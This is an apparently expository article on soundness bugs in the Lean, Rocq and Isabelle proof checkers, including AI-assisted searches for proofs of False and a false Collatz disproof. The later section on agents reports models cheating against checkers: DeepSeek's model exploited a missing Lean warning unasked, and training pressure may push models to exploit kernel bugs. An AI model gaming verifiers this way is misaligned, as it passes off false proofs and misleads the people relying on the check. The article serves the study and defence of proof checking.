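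The calculation also assumes that the false proof was drawn at random. An AI system that searches for whatever the checkers accept is more likely to find the rare false proof that they all accept, if one exists. In July 2026, two kernels accepted the same false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

So pᵏ is far too optimistic, and nobody knows the correct value. A second kernel is still worth running, because past bugs such as the false recursor rule affected one major kernel and not the other, and nanoda checks all of Mathlib in 16 minutes. But the kernels' origins matter more than their number. The official kernel, nanoda and one kernel written from scratch are probably a better combination than nanoda and five of its forks.

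### When sound checkers disagree

If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, one of them may have a soundness bug, but the disagreement often has a harmless cause. The arena's 30 corner cases are tests where, as far as anyone knows, either answer is safe. The official kernel and nanoda disagree on five of them. nanoda accepts three that the official kernel rejects, and rejects two that the official kernel accepts.

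Some disagreements are about what belongs in the rules. In January, nanoda accepted declarations labeled as theorems although their types were not propositions. Hanson asked whether this mattered for soundness, since the difference between a theorem and a definition is almost cosmetic at this level. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove False this way, but preferred checkers to follow the official kernel on such points. Bailey added the check within an hour of Hanson's question.

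Others come from the incomplete equality test. One group of three tests appears to concern a chain of equalities. The official kernel and nanoda accept each half of the chain but reject the direct step from one end to the other. If a proof relied on the direct step, an author could make it pass by inserting the middle expression. Another sound kernel might verify the equality without that expression and accept the original proof.

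Such differences don't threaten soundness, but they are inconvenient for anyone who runs several kernels. Comparator accepts a solution only if every kernel the user has selected accepts it, so each additional kernel is another one that could reject a valid proof. When that happens, someone has to find the declaration on which the kernels disagree and check it against Lean's rules. A majority vote would be a mistake, because related kernels can share a bug and outvote the only kernel without it.

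## Rocq and Isabelle, and an AI search for proofs of False

Rocq and Isabelle can both list the assumptions a theorem depends on and re-check a finished proof, but the re-check relies largely on the same code as the original check. Neither system has anything comparable to the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena.

### What Print Assumptions reports

Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms` is `Print Assumptions`. According to the Rocq Prover manual, it lists every axiom, parameter and variable that a theorem depends on, and prints "Closed under the global context" if there are none. Rocq users can switch off parts of the kernel's checking, and `Print Assumptions` also names the definitions that relied on this, which Lean's report leaves out. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (Boulier, 2019) introduced commands for switching off three checks.

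One of these checks is for termination. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, show why it matters:

```
Unset Guard Checking.
Fixpoint boom (x : nat) {struct x} : False := boom x.
```

The function `boom` is supposed to take a number and return a proof of False. It never returns, because it keeps calling itself with the same number. But its type is correct, so `boom 0` counts as a proof of False. Normally the guard checker in Rocq's kernel, which tests whether recursive functions terminate, would reject `boom`. The checker allows a function to call itself only on a structurally smaller argument, such as n when the original argument was n + 1.

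The positivity check does a similar job for inductive types:

```
Unset Positivity Checking.
Inductive Bad := mk : (Bad -> False) -> Bad.
```

Each member of `Bad` contains a function that turns any member of `Bad` into a proof of False. Let `f` be the function that extracts the function inside a member and applies it to that same member. Then `mk f` is a member of `Bad`, and `f` applied to `mk f` is a proof of False.

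The third check, on universe levels, prevents a type from containing itself, even indirectly. Such a type would allow a contradiction similar to the paradoxes of early set theory.

Other settings change Rocq's logic without switching off a check. One of them, impredicative `Set`, lets the definition of a data type refer to all data types, including itself. If a project imports a library compiled with this setting, the report may not mention it unless the user sets the flag `Printing All Assumptions`. The developers' list of critical bugs, in Debian's *critical-bugs.md*, records that axioms in Rocq's own library of real numbers once contradicted impredicative `Set`. An auditor would have needed to see both assumptions to notice the problem.

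`Print Assumptions` has had gaps like those in Lean's command. Until version 9.2, it did not look for axioms in the statements of other axioms. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* reports that another gap was still open in version 9.2.0. It involves functors, which are modules that take other modules as input. An author can prove False in a module with universe checking off, then pass that module to a functor that copies the proof into a new definition. The copy carries no record of the missing check, so `Print Assumptions` lists no assumptions for it.

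Another bug affected universe checking, which an author can switch off inside a module. Rocq should switch it on again when the module ends, but OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes how one part of the kernel kept it off. Rocq then reported that the check was on while it accepted a proof of False, and `Print Assumptions` again gave a clean report. OSV listed no fix in August 2026, but the Fedora bug record opened by Vasilev (2026) lists Rocq 9.3.0 packages as fixed in October.

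### What rocqchk checks again

`rocqchk`, formerly `coqchk`, is a separate program that reads Rocq's compiled `.vo` files and type-checks their contents again. By default it also checks all the libraries they depend on, whereas Lean's `leanchecker` does so only with `--fresh`. Custom tactics can add arbitrary code to Rocq, and that code can put incorrect entries into a compiled file. `rocqchk` doesn't run that code, and it rejects the functor trick above, for example.

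The Rocq Prover manual notes that `rocqchk` checks names, types and bodies, but not notation or the short names that people normally read. A file could make the short name `False` refer to the proposition True and then appear to prove False. The check guarantees only that nobody has proved the proposition with the full name `Corelib.Init.Logic.False`. An auditor should therefore read a theorem's statement with full names, which the option `Printing Fully Qualified` has displayed since version 9.2.

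A large project can save time with `-admit`, which skips libraries that an earlier run checked. The manual warns that an attacker could replace a library between the two runs.

Although `rocqchk` runs separately, it shares important code with the kernel. An indexing mistake in one function made both the kernel's guard checker and `rocqchk` fail on some valid recursive functions until Gross (2026) fixed it in June 2026. This mistake did not let false proofs through, but a mistake in shared code that did could affect both programs.

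The list of critical bugs shows where the two programs differ, because for many entries it records whether `coqchk` had the same bug:

| Bug | Was `coqchk` affected? |
|---|---|
| Memory corruption in the kernel's fast evaluators | No, it does not include them |
| `Print Assumptions` misses universe checking that was off when a functor was applied | No, it rejects the file |
| Comparison of modules treats built-in operations as equal to anything | Yes |
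| Incorrect information about which names refer to the same object | Yes |
| Too little checking of declarations of built-in types and operations | Yes, and only `coqchk` |

So `rocqchk` is most useful for catching errors in Rocq's fast evaluators, its bookkeeping and some parts of its module system. For example, Enrico Tassi ran it on the Mathematical Components library and discovered that Rocq's compiled files were missing some constraints on universe levels. `rocqchk` is much less useful for catching errors in the rules that it and Rocq apply with the same code.

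### Isabelle's oracles

In Isabelle, an oracle is code that can create a theorem without deriving it from the kernel's rules. The kernel records the oracle's name in the theorem and passes it on to every theorem derived from that one. The command `thm_oracles` prints these names. For example, Isabelle implements `sorry` with an oracle called `skip_proof`, so `thm_oracles` lists `skip_proof` for any theorem that relies on a `sorry`, even one several files away.

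The list that `thm_oracles` produces is narrower than Lean's or Rocq's axiom report. It omits axioms that a user declares with the command `axiomatization`, because these are not oracles. An auditor has to look for them separately.

The record of oracles is useful even with a strict build. The command `isabelle build` should reject `sorry` by default, but in Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, it did not. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, explains that a default setting for displaying results made the build treat commands as interactive, and Isabelle allows `sorry` in interactive mode. The developers replaced the release in January 2026. Until then, an AI agent that had to produce a successful build could have left proofs unfinished without any deliberate trick, but `thm_oracles` would have listed `skip_proof` for the affected theorems.

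Isabelle also uses oracles for fast computation. The proof method `eval` runs compiled code, much as `native_decide` does in Lean. The method `normalization` uses normalization by evaluation, which translates a term into a program, runs it and translates the result back into a term. Unlike ordinary compiled code, it can handle unknown values, such as when showing that reversing [x, y] gives [y, x] without knowing x or y.

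In 2025 a bug in normalization by evaluation made Isabelle accept incorrect results. Isabelle's small LCF-style kernel gave no protection, because the method returns its answer as an oracle instead of deriving it through a series of inferences in the kernel. An auditor who rejected every oracle would have avoided these errors but also lost the method's correct results. Auditors face the same choice with the false string computation that Trail of Bits found in Lean.

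### Re-checking an Isabelle proof

Isabelle's kernel normally discards the steps of a proof, so an auditor who wants to recheck them must first rebuild the theory with full proof recording. This takes much more memory and time because the kernel attaches a complete proof term to each theorem.

The stored term leaves out some types and other details that Isabelle can work out from the context, and a reconstruction step restores them. Isabelle's proof checker then goes through the term and calls the kernel's primitive rules again. The auditor then compares the resulting theorem with the original.

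This check does not depend on the tactics or automatic provers that found the proof, but it uses the same kernel. It also cannot check what an oracle did, because the proof term contains only the oracle's name and its claim. The proof terms would be more valuable as input for an independently written checker, in the same way as Lean's export files.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent to search proof checkers for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found some other bugs. Experts supplied hints, which were more precise for some systems than others.

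The task suits an AI agent because the result is easy to confirm. The agent can write a file, run the checker and see whether the checker accepts the contradiction. It doesn't need to convince anyone that suspicious code is dangerous.

At least two of the Rocq bugs that Stérin is credited with were in the guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one that involves recursive functions defined inside another recursive function. The following sketch shows the idea, leaving out the counter that makes the inner functions acceptable on their own:

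```
outer(0)     = 0
outer(k + 1) = ping(k)
    where ping(x) = pong(x + 1)
          pong(x) = 1 + outer(x)
```

The call from `outer(k + 1)` to `ping(k)` passes a smaller number. If `ping` and `pong` never changed x, the later call to `outer(x)` would also be safe. The guard checker checked for such changes only in functions that call themselves. Neither `ping` nor `pong` does, so it treated x as unchanged and missed the increase from x to x + 1.

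The result is a loop in which `outer(1)` calls `ping(0)`, which calls `pong(1)`, which returns `1 + outer(1)`. This makes `outer(1)` equal to itself plus one, which is impossible for a natural number, so a proof of False follows.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes the other bug. A recursive function can pass itself as an argument to a second recursive function, which then applies it to a value that is not smaller. The guard checker did not follow such calls. An author could use this to define a type T that Rocq treats as identical to T → False. Let t be the function that takes a member x of T and applies x to itself, which is allowed because x is also a function from T to False. Then t has type T → False, which is the same as T, so t applied to itself is a proof of False.

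`Print Assumptions` would not have exposed either bug. Both proofs use no axioms and leave every check on, so the command prints "Closed under the global context". `rocqchk` would probably have accepted them too, since it shares the guard checker's code. The other five may behave differently. For example, `rocqchk` might have rejected a proof of False that depended on one of the fast evaluators.

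Rocq 9.2.0 fixed both guard checker bugs. Someone who receives an older Rocq proof from an untrusted source should therefore re-check it with a current version, not just with the `rocqchk` from the original version. Even a current version may have undiscovered bugs of this kind. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another guard checker bug, credited to Yann Leray, that was still present in 9.2.0.

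### Why the guard checker is a weak point

Rocq's guard checker has about 1,000 lines of code. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version, which appeared in 1994, and several people have since extended or restricted it. Tan and Forster note that the checker has no exact specification, so nobody can yet prove it correct. They have rewritten it in Rocq itself as a first step towards such a proof.

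Any change to the rules that allows more valid functions can also let in an invalid one. In 2024, Hugo Herbelin relaxed the rules for functions nested inside other functions, to make some common definitions easier to write. This change very likely caused the bug in the `outer` example, which involves the same feature and first appeared in version 8.20, released that year.

People had also found such bugs without Stérin's agent. The release notes for Rocq 9.1.0, from September 2025, list four guard checker fixes. Three removed inconsistencies in Rocq itself, and the fourth removed a conflict with propositional extensionality, which is one of Lean's standard axioms but optional in Rocq.

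Lean's kernel has no guard checker. Lean's elaborator translates recursive functions into recursors, and the kernel checks the result. If the translation goes wrong, the kernel should reject the term. This is an advantage of Lean's design, though the kernel must still implement the rules for recursors correctly, and several independent kernels in the arena did not.

### What the counts leave out

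A search finds only some of the bugs that exist, so Stérin's counts are not enough to rank Lean's official kernel first and Rocq last. Suppose a kernel has five soundness bugs and the agent has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability that it finds none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If better hints raise the chance of finding each bug to 50%, the probability of finding none falls to about 3%. Since the hints differed in precision, a difference in counts could come from the hints, the kernels or both.

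The result also depends on the model and the date. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release note from Lean (2026).

The number seven depends on whether one counts mistakes in the code, bug reports or proofs of False. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) links the `outer` bug to a fix that closed three bug reports. An agent can turn one mistake into several proofs of False, or combine several mistakes into one proof. A proof that works in an ordinary file with every check on is a greater threat to an auditor than one that needs a specially crafted compiled file.

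Totals of past errors have similar problems. The version 8.20 edition of the Rocq developers' list, which goes back to version 8.0, had 49 fixed bugs and six open ones. These include memory errors, missing entries in `Print Assumptions` and bugs only in `coqchk`, so the total is not a count of kernel soundness bugs. Rocq also has a long history, and its developers document its mistakes unusually well. A system without such a list would have a lower total, but its users would find it harder to tell which old proofs to check again.

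## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Stérin's search in March 2026 found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. Two turned up in July, one of them in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

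On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the verified proof checker Candle, published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and its axiom report was empty. Both Lean's kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

### From disproof to patch

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel. He reduced the disproof to a small proof of False that did not involve Collatz sequences, and reported the bug as Lean issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. The patch release, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day as the report.

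The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug let false proofs pass even comparator. The false proof survived export to plain text, and comparator then replayed it through the same faulty kernel.

The security researcher Jonathan Brossard built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) reports that `#print axioms` listed no axioms for it and that `leanchecker` accepted it on replay. An auditor would therefore have seen no sign of a problem, whereas `#print axioms` did list a native axiom for the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits later published.

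Brossard sent this advisory to a security mailing list on 2 August and rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10. The advisory points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires mathematical proofs. Anyone who had used Lean for such proofs would need to recheck them with a repaired kernel. Brossard also complained that the Lean project offered no private way to report vulnerabilities. The advisory said that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean 4.32.2, released five days earlier, contained it.

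### The argument that the kernel never checked

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is nested if one of its constructors takes a value of another type built from the type being defined. The following harmless example defines a box with a number as its label, and then a tree that can contain a boxed tree:

```
inductive Box (A : Type) (label : Nat) where
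  | mk : A → Box A label

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | wrap : Box Tree 7 → Tree
```

Before checking `Tree`, the kernel makes a copy of `Box` that holds only trees, which we can call `BoxTree`. Its constructor takes a `Tree` and returns a `BoxTree`. The kernel then checks `Tree` and `BoxTree` together, as two types that refer to each other.

The 7 does not occur in `BoxTree`, because the constructor of `Box` stores only the contents, not the label. A parameter like `label` is called a phantom parameter. The kernel checked the copy but never checked the 7.

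The omission is harmless here because 7 is a number, as `Box` requires. But an attacker could replace the 7 with an expression that contains a type error. The kernel would then accept the declaration, and later steps that rely on it could lead to a proof of False. The repaired kernel checks these arguments even though they disappear from the copy.

Anyone who typed such a declaration into an ordinary Lean file would get an error, because the elaborator, which is not part of Lean's trusted code, checks every argument. The false disproof avoided this check by using a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel, which is trusted but missed the mistake.

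Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write this attack. De Moura calls that misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. This seems right, because if the kernel is safe only when the elaborator works correctly, then the elaborator is part of the trusted base, and the main reason for having a small kernel disappears.

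### Why nanoda accepted it too

nanoda did check the argument in question, so it did not have the official kernel's bug. It had a different one. In Lean, a structure is a record with several fields, and a projection is an expression that reads one of them. Each projection names the type of structure it reads from. An older version of nanoda did not verify that this name matched the value, which is like reading line 3 of a form without checking that it is the right form.

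The hidden argument in the disproof was a mismatched projection of this kind. The official kernel never checked it, and the old version of nanoda checked it but accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed a version of nanoda that was only a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation: models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, so several bugs were found at once.

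De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. Brossard concluded that checking with a second kernel had not been sufficient. Both are right, because checking with nanoda protected only users who had updated it that week.

The two bugs were unrelated, but a single bad expression in the proof exploited both. A public report of a bug in one kernel gives an attacker half of such a combination. Until users install the update, the attacker can concentrate on the other kernel.

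In response, Lean's developers made comparator's public website run nanoda by default and began following nanoda's changes daily. Adding lean4lean would not have helped in July, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code and had the same bug. In the arena, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the repaired versions of all three kernels reject the proof. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, which the arena keeps for comparison, still accepts it.

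### Other kernel bugs of that summer

Lean 4.32.1, released three days before Kumar published the disproof, fixed the bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug involved opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. The kernel did not ensure that these contents were free of leftover variables, meaning variables that no surrounding function or "for all" introduces. A leftover variable can act as an assumption that appears in neither the theorem's statement nor the axiom report.

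According to Lean, an attacker could exploit this only with a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks, such as Limperg's `falso`, already worked. Comparator was therefore safe without a second kernel.

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led Lean's developers to make six fixes. According to The Lean Language Reference, only one concerned a soundness bug that also worked against comparator. Lean has special rules for propositions, and the kernel sometimes failed to recognize that a complicated universe level could equal the level of propositions. nanoda caught everything in this first group.

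The search continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed several more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes two of them in the kernel's logic and others in the software underneath it.

#### A hash collision that survived replay

One of the two came from an attempt to save time by not repeating comparisons. The kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated all members of a group as equal. Lean's equality test is incomplete, so the kernel may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm directly that A equals C. With the groups, it could accept the third equality after confirming the first two. This is mathematically correct, but it meant that the same question could get different answers depending on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

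The answer also depended on hashes, short numbers that a program calculates from expressions to compare them quickly. The kernel used its groups only if two expressions had the same hash. Different expressions normally have different hashes, but an attacker can search for two that share one.

This matters when the kernel generates a recursor. It works out the recursor's type in one pass and its computation rules in another, and any check made in both passes must give the same result. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit in which hashes collide during the first pass but not the second, so the type includes an induction hypothesis that the rule doesn't supply. The next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis, and the mismatch leads to a proof of False.

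Replay did not catch the bad recursor because the affected kernels made the same mistake when they regenerated it. Comparator would have accepted the proof if it had checked it with only the official kernel. nanoda builds recursors independently, so it rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent produced from Selsam's finding.

The repaired kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared. As a new safeguard, it also checks that each rule of a newly generated recursor returns a result of the declared type.

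#### A bug that nanoda shared

nanoda did not catch the other logical bug. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone read ordinary data out of a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain "true" and another "false", and since the proofs are equal, true would equal false. The kernel therefore tests whether an expression is a proposition before it allows a projection.

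The test could not reach a result for some expressions. The kernel should have rejected them as badly formed, but it treated them as not being propositions and skipped the safeguard. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug, although it follows the official kernel more closely than nanoda does in most other ways.

After correcting the test, the developers found that the code for inductive types still contained a copy of the old version. A comment beside that copy said it should have used the shared test. Selsam also used OpenAI's internal models to produce a variant that involves no projection. In Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, this variant depends only on the axiom `propext`, so its report would look like that of an ordinary theorem. The arena's tests now cover this bug, and nanoda accepted no invalid proof in the November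 round.

#### Bugs underneath the kernel

Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can delete objects that are no longer in use. The counter has 32 bits, and an attacker could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Lean would then delete an object that was still in use, and the attacker could extend this into a proof of False. nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

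The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, because their bugs could produce wrong results in rare cases. It also limits numbers in the kernel to 128 MB by default.

Since Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check --paranoid` also runs a copy of the official kernel with stricter memory management. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this copy stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

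The table shows how comparator and nanoda would have handled these bugs before Lean's developers fixed them. "Current nanoda" means the newest version at the time.

| Bug | Fixed in Lean | Comparator with only the official kernel | Current nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in opaque definitions | 4.32.1 | Safe | Not needed |
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Accepts the false proof | Rejects it |
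| Unrecognized level of propositions | 4.33.0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Hash collision and grouped equalities | 4.33.1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Overflowing reference counter | 4.33.1 | Uncertain | Unaffected |

### Whether the kernel does too much

Paulson (2026) responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* two days after the fix. Paulson stressed that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but argued that systems like Lean and Rocq make them more likely by building complicated features into the kernel. The Lean bug involved nested inductive types, and several Rocq bugs involved pattern matching in recursive functions.

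Isabelle's kernel contains neither feature. Its users derive both from a few basic principles. To define the natural numbers, for example, one can take the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then prove that this set exists and that induction works for it. Recursive functions take longer. One starts from a relation with no infinite descending chains and proves by induction that the function exists. Paulson admits that the work is "like breaking rocks", but a bug in the code that automates it makes a proof fail and doesn't let a false theorem through.

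Paulson also argued that stored proof terms are not worth the memory they use, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Paulson compared stored proof terms to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer and then does not work when the first car breaks down.

The events of August weaken this second argument. Four bugs in the table worked against comparator with the official kernel, and nanoda rejected the false proofs for three of them. A user who ran both kernels would therefore often have had protection that a single kernel could not give. These cases don't show a second kernel exposing an unknown bug in a real proof, though, because people already knew the proofs were false. De Moura replies that proof terms also let the checker run in a separate process from the code that built the proof.

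Paulson's first argument holds up better. The Collatz bug and the hash-collision bug both involved inductive types, as did several of Selsam's smaller findings. De Moura insists that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, agrees that the theory of nested types always looked plausible and that the risk lies in the "hairy bookkeeping" needed to implement them. Their view answers doubts about the logic, but it rather supports Paulson's point that complicated bookkeeping does not belong in a kernel.

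Breitner has also shown that much of this work can be done outside the kernel. In August he released lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the rebuilt versions. It caught both exploits of the hash-collision bug. However, proofs have to cite the rebuilt rules as theorems, whereas Lean's kernel applies the original rules automatically when it compares expressions, so replacing the old types would probably break many existing proofs.

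A small logical kernel would not have prevented every bug in the table. The reference counter and the arithmetic library sit below the logic, and an LCF-style kernel also relies on a runtime that can contain bugs.

### Whether AI agents exploit such bugs unasked

After the Collatz report, de Moura predicted, "This is going to keep happening." He said AI systems were very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. By November some people were ready to conclude that a Lean check is little evidence that an AI-written proof is correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, rejects both this view and the opposite one, that an AI-written proof is certainly correct if it passes the check. It advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before relying on it.

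Finding a bug on request is different from cheating. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. The known facts about the Collatz disproof don't contradict him. Kumar used AI assistance, but that doesn't establish that a model chose to deceive anyone.

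Breitner's observation is reassuring about kernels, but it depends on what counts as trying. DeepSeek's model exploited Lean's missing `apply?` warning although nobody had asked it to, and training against a checker with an undiscovered kernel bug could lead a model to exploit that bug too.

Two specialists in formal verification have publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, is wrong, and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. The error may be an exploited bug or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

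The bettor who expects this to happen has a background in security. AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can check the answers, and models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. The bettor thinks that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it is unreasonable to assume that models won't misbehave under such pressure. It is also unclear whether OpenAI found all of the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model was cheating in training. Human reviewers are easy to fool, as contests for deliberately unreadable code show.

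The other bettor writes Lean metaprograms and expects more kernel bugs and more cheating too. The two disagree about how long a false proof could survive expert examination. Lean lets experts inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that works against the kernel tends to look odd when inspected another way. For example, the bad declaration in the Collatz disproof causes one error when written as ordinary Lean source and another when examined in the editor. Code that bypasses the elaborator also has to call a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. If they suspect a kernel bug, they can load the export file into a fresh process and study it without running any of the author's code.

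Experts would probably catch another proof like Kumar's. Gopinathan's report came three days after the proof was published, but even the security specialist grants that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheating. The Lean programmer concedes that the same trick would be much harder to find in a project of 100 million lines.

The part of the bet about wrong statements favours the security specialist. Most of the inspections above check for malformed declarations, and a statement can be wrong without one. For example, the definition that made an equation trivially true in the MIP* = RE project was well formed.

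## Kernels with a proof of correctness, and the Riemann hypothesis proof

People trust the kernels described so far because they have survived tests and attacks. A verified kernel also comes with a formal proof about what it accepts. By October 2026 Lean shipped with two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, and in November both accepted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What it means to verify a kernel

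Logicians usually show that a logic is free of contradictions by giving it a model in set theory. For Lean, the model assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term of the type. For example, Nat becomes the set of natural numbers, and the term 2 + 3 becomes the number 5. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set.

Suppose someone proves that every file a kernel accepts has such a model. If an accepted file contained a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so the kernel can't accept the file. The argument works only if the set theory is consistent, because an inconsistent one would also prove that the empty set has a member.

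This guarantee covers only the files a kernel accepts, so a program that rejects every file satisfies it too. It also can't extend to arbitrary axioms, because a file that uses False as an axiom has no model. It can hold only for proofs whose axioms are true in the model, as Lean's three standard axioms are, so the axiom report is still necessary with a verified kernel.

The best-known earlier example is Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. It is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition with a very small kernel. They wrote it in CakeML, whose compiler is verified, and did the proofs in HOL4. They proved, down to the machine code that runs, that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof was easier because higher-order logic is much simpler than Lean's logic, with no universe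 levels or inductive types in the kernel.

### A checker that justified every step

Reports of kernel bugs were piling up in the summer of 2026, and Breitner wanted a quicker solution for Lean than the obvious one, which was to wait for Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean. On 30 July, two days after the report of the Collatz bug, he asked Claude for a checker that would prove each of its own steps correct as it ran, and so didn't need to be correct in general.

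The checker was a fork of nanoda that contained a small LCF-style proof system for set theory. Each Lean expression e stands for a set, written [e]. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it had to prove [e] = [e′], and whenever it inferred that e had type t, it had to prove [e] ∈ [t]. A mistake in the checker would leave it without a proof, so it could not silently accept something false.

After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Carrying the set-theoretic statements around took a lot of extra work, and function application added more. Simplifying (fun x => x + 1) 4 to 4 + 1 requires a proof that 4 is in the function's domain. Lean's typing rules normally settle this, because an application has a type only if the argument fits the function. The set-theoretic statement may establish only that the result is a natural number,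 which is weaker, because under a common convention applying a function outside its domain gives the empty set, which also represents the number 0. The checker therefore had to work out the types again before each such step, just to write the proof. Breitner calls this the "certification tax". He abandoned the checker and published its code as a record.

### Rebuilding inductive types

One part of the abandoned checker survived as lean-inductive-models, the tool that caught the hash-collision exploits. It grew out of a difference between Lean, which has two kinds of equality, and set theory, which has one. Lean's kernel accepts n + 0 and n as equal because it can compute one from the other. It can't do this for 0 + n and n, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so a user has to prove 0 + n = n by induction. Even after that, the kernel won't automatically replace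 one with the other. In set theory, anything proved equal is interchangeable.

Breitner needed the second kind of reasoning for nested inductive types. In the earlier example, the official kernel works out the rules for the pair `Tree` and `BoxTree` and then copies them back to the original type. lean-inductive-models does the same but also generates ordinary Lean theorems proving that the copied rules hold.

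He then applied the idea to every other kind of inductive type. The finished tool needs only five basic types: equality (`Eq`), quotients (`Quot`), the natural numbers (`Nat`), a type with one member (`PUnit`) and a type of pairs (`PSigma'`). It builds everything else from these and proves the rules for recursion and projection. For example, suppose a type of shapes has the constructors `circle` and `square`, each of which takes a size. One could represent a circle of size 3 as the pair (0, 3) and a square of size 3 as (1, 3), and define a function on shapes by looking at the first number. The rules for shapes then become theorems about pairs. This helps anyone verifying a checker, because the hardest rules to justify no longer have to be taken as basic.

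### con-leche

con-leche is a kernel for Lean, written in Lean, with a complete consistency proof. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows one that Carneiro had worked out in 2019 for an earlier version of Lean's logic.

Such a theorem rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the kernel. If con-leche had not checked the hidden argument in the Collatz disproof, for example, it would have accepted a file with no model, and the correctness proof would have failed at that point. Someone still has to read the theorem, though not Claude's proof of it. As with any other AI-written theorem, the definitions could be wrong. If "model" or "accepts" were defined incorrectly, the proof could be valid without showing that the kernel is correct.

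The theorem also doesn't require con-leche to follow the official kernel exactly. Among the 30 corner cases in the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche accepts nine that the official kernel rejects. The theorem shows that accepting them is harmless, so nobody has to argue this case by case, as they would for an ordinary kernel. In November, con-leche made no errors on the tests with a set answer, but it declined nine of them, including a large valid file called `cedar`.

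Unlike the abandoned checker, con-leche is fast, because its proof was finished before it ran on any user's file. De Moura reports that on Mathlib it executes 69% as many processor instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. In the arena, which adds up the time used by all threads, a later version took 17.0 minutes, while the official kernel took 33.7.

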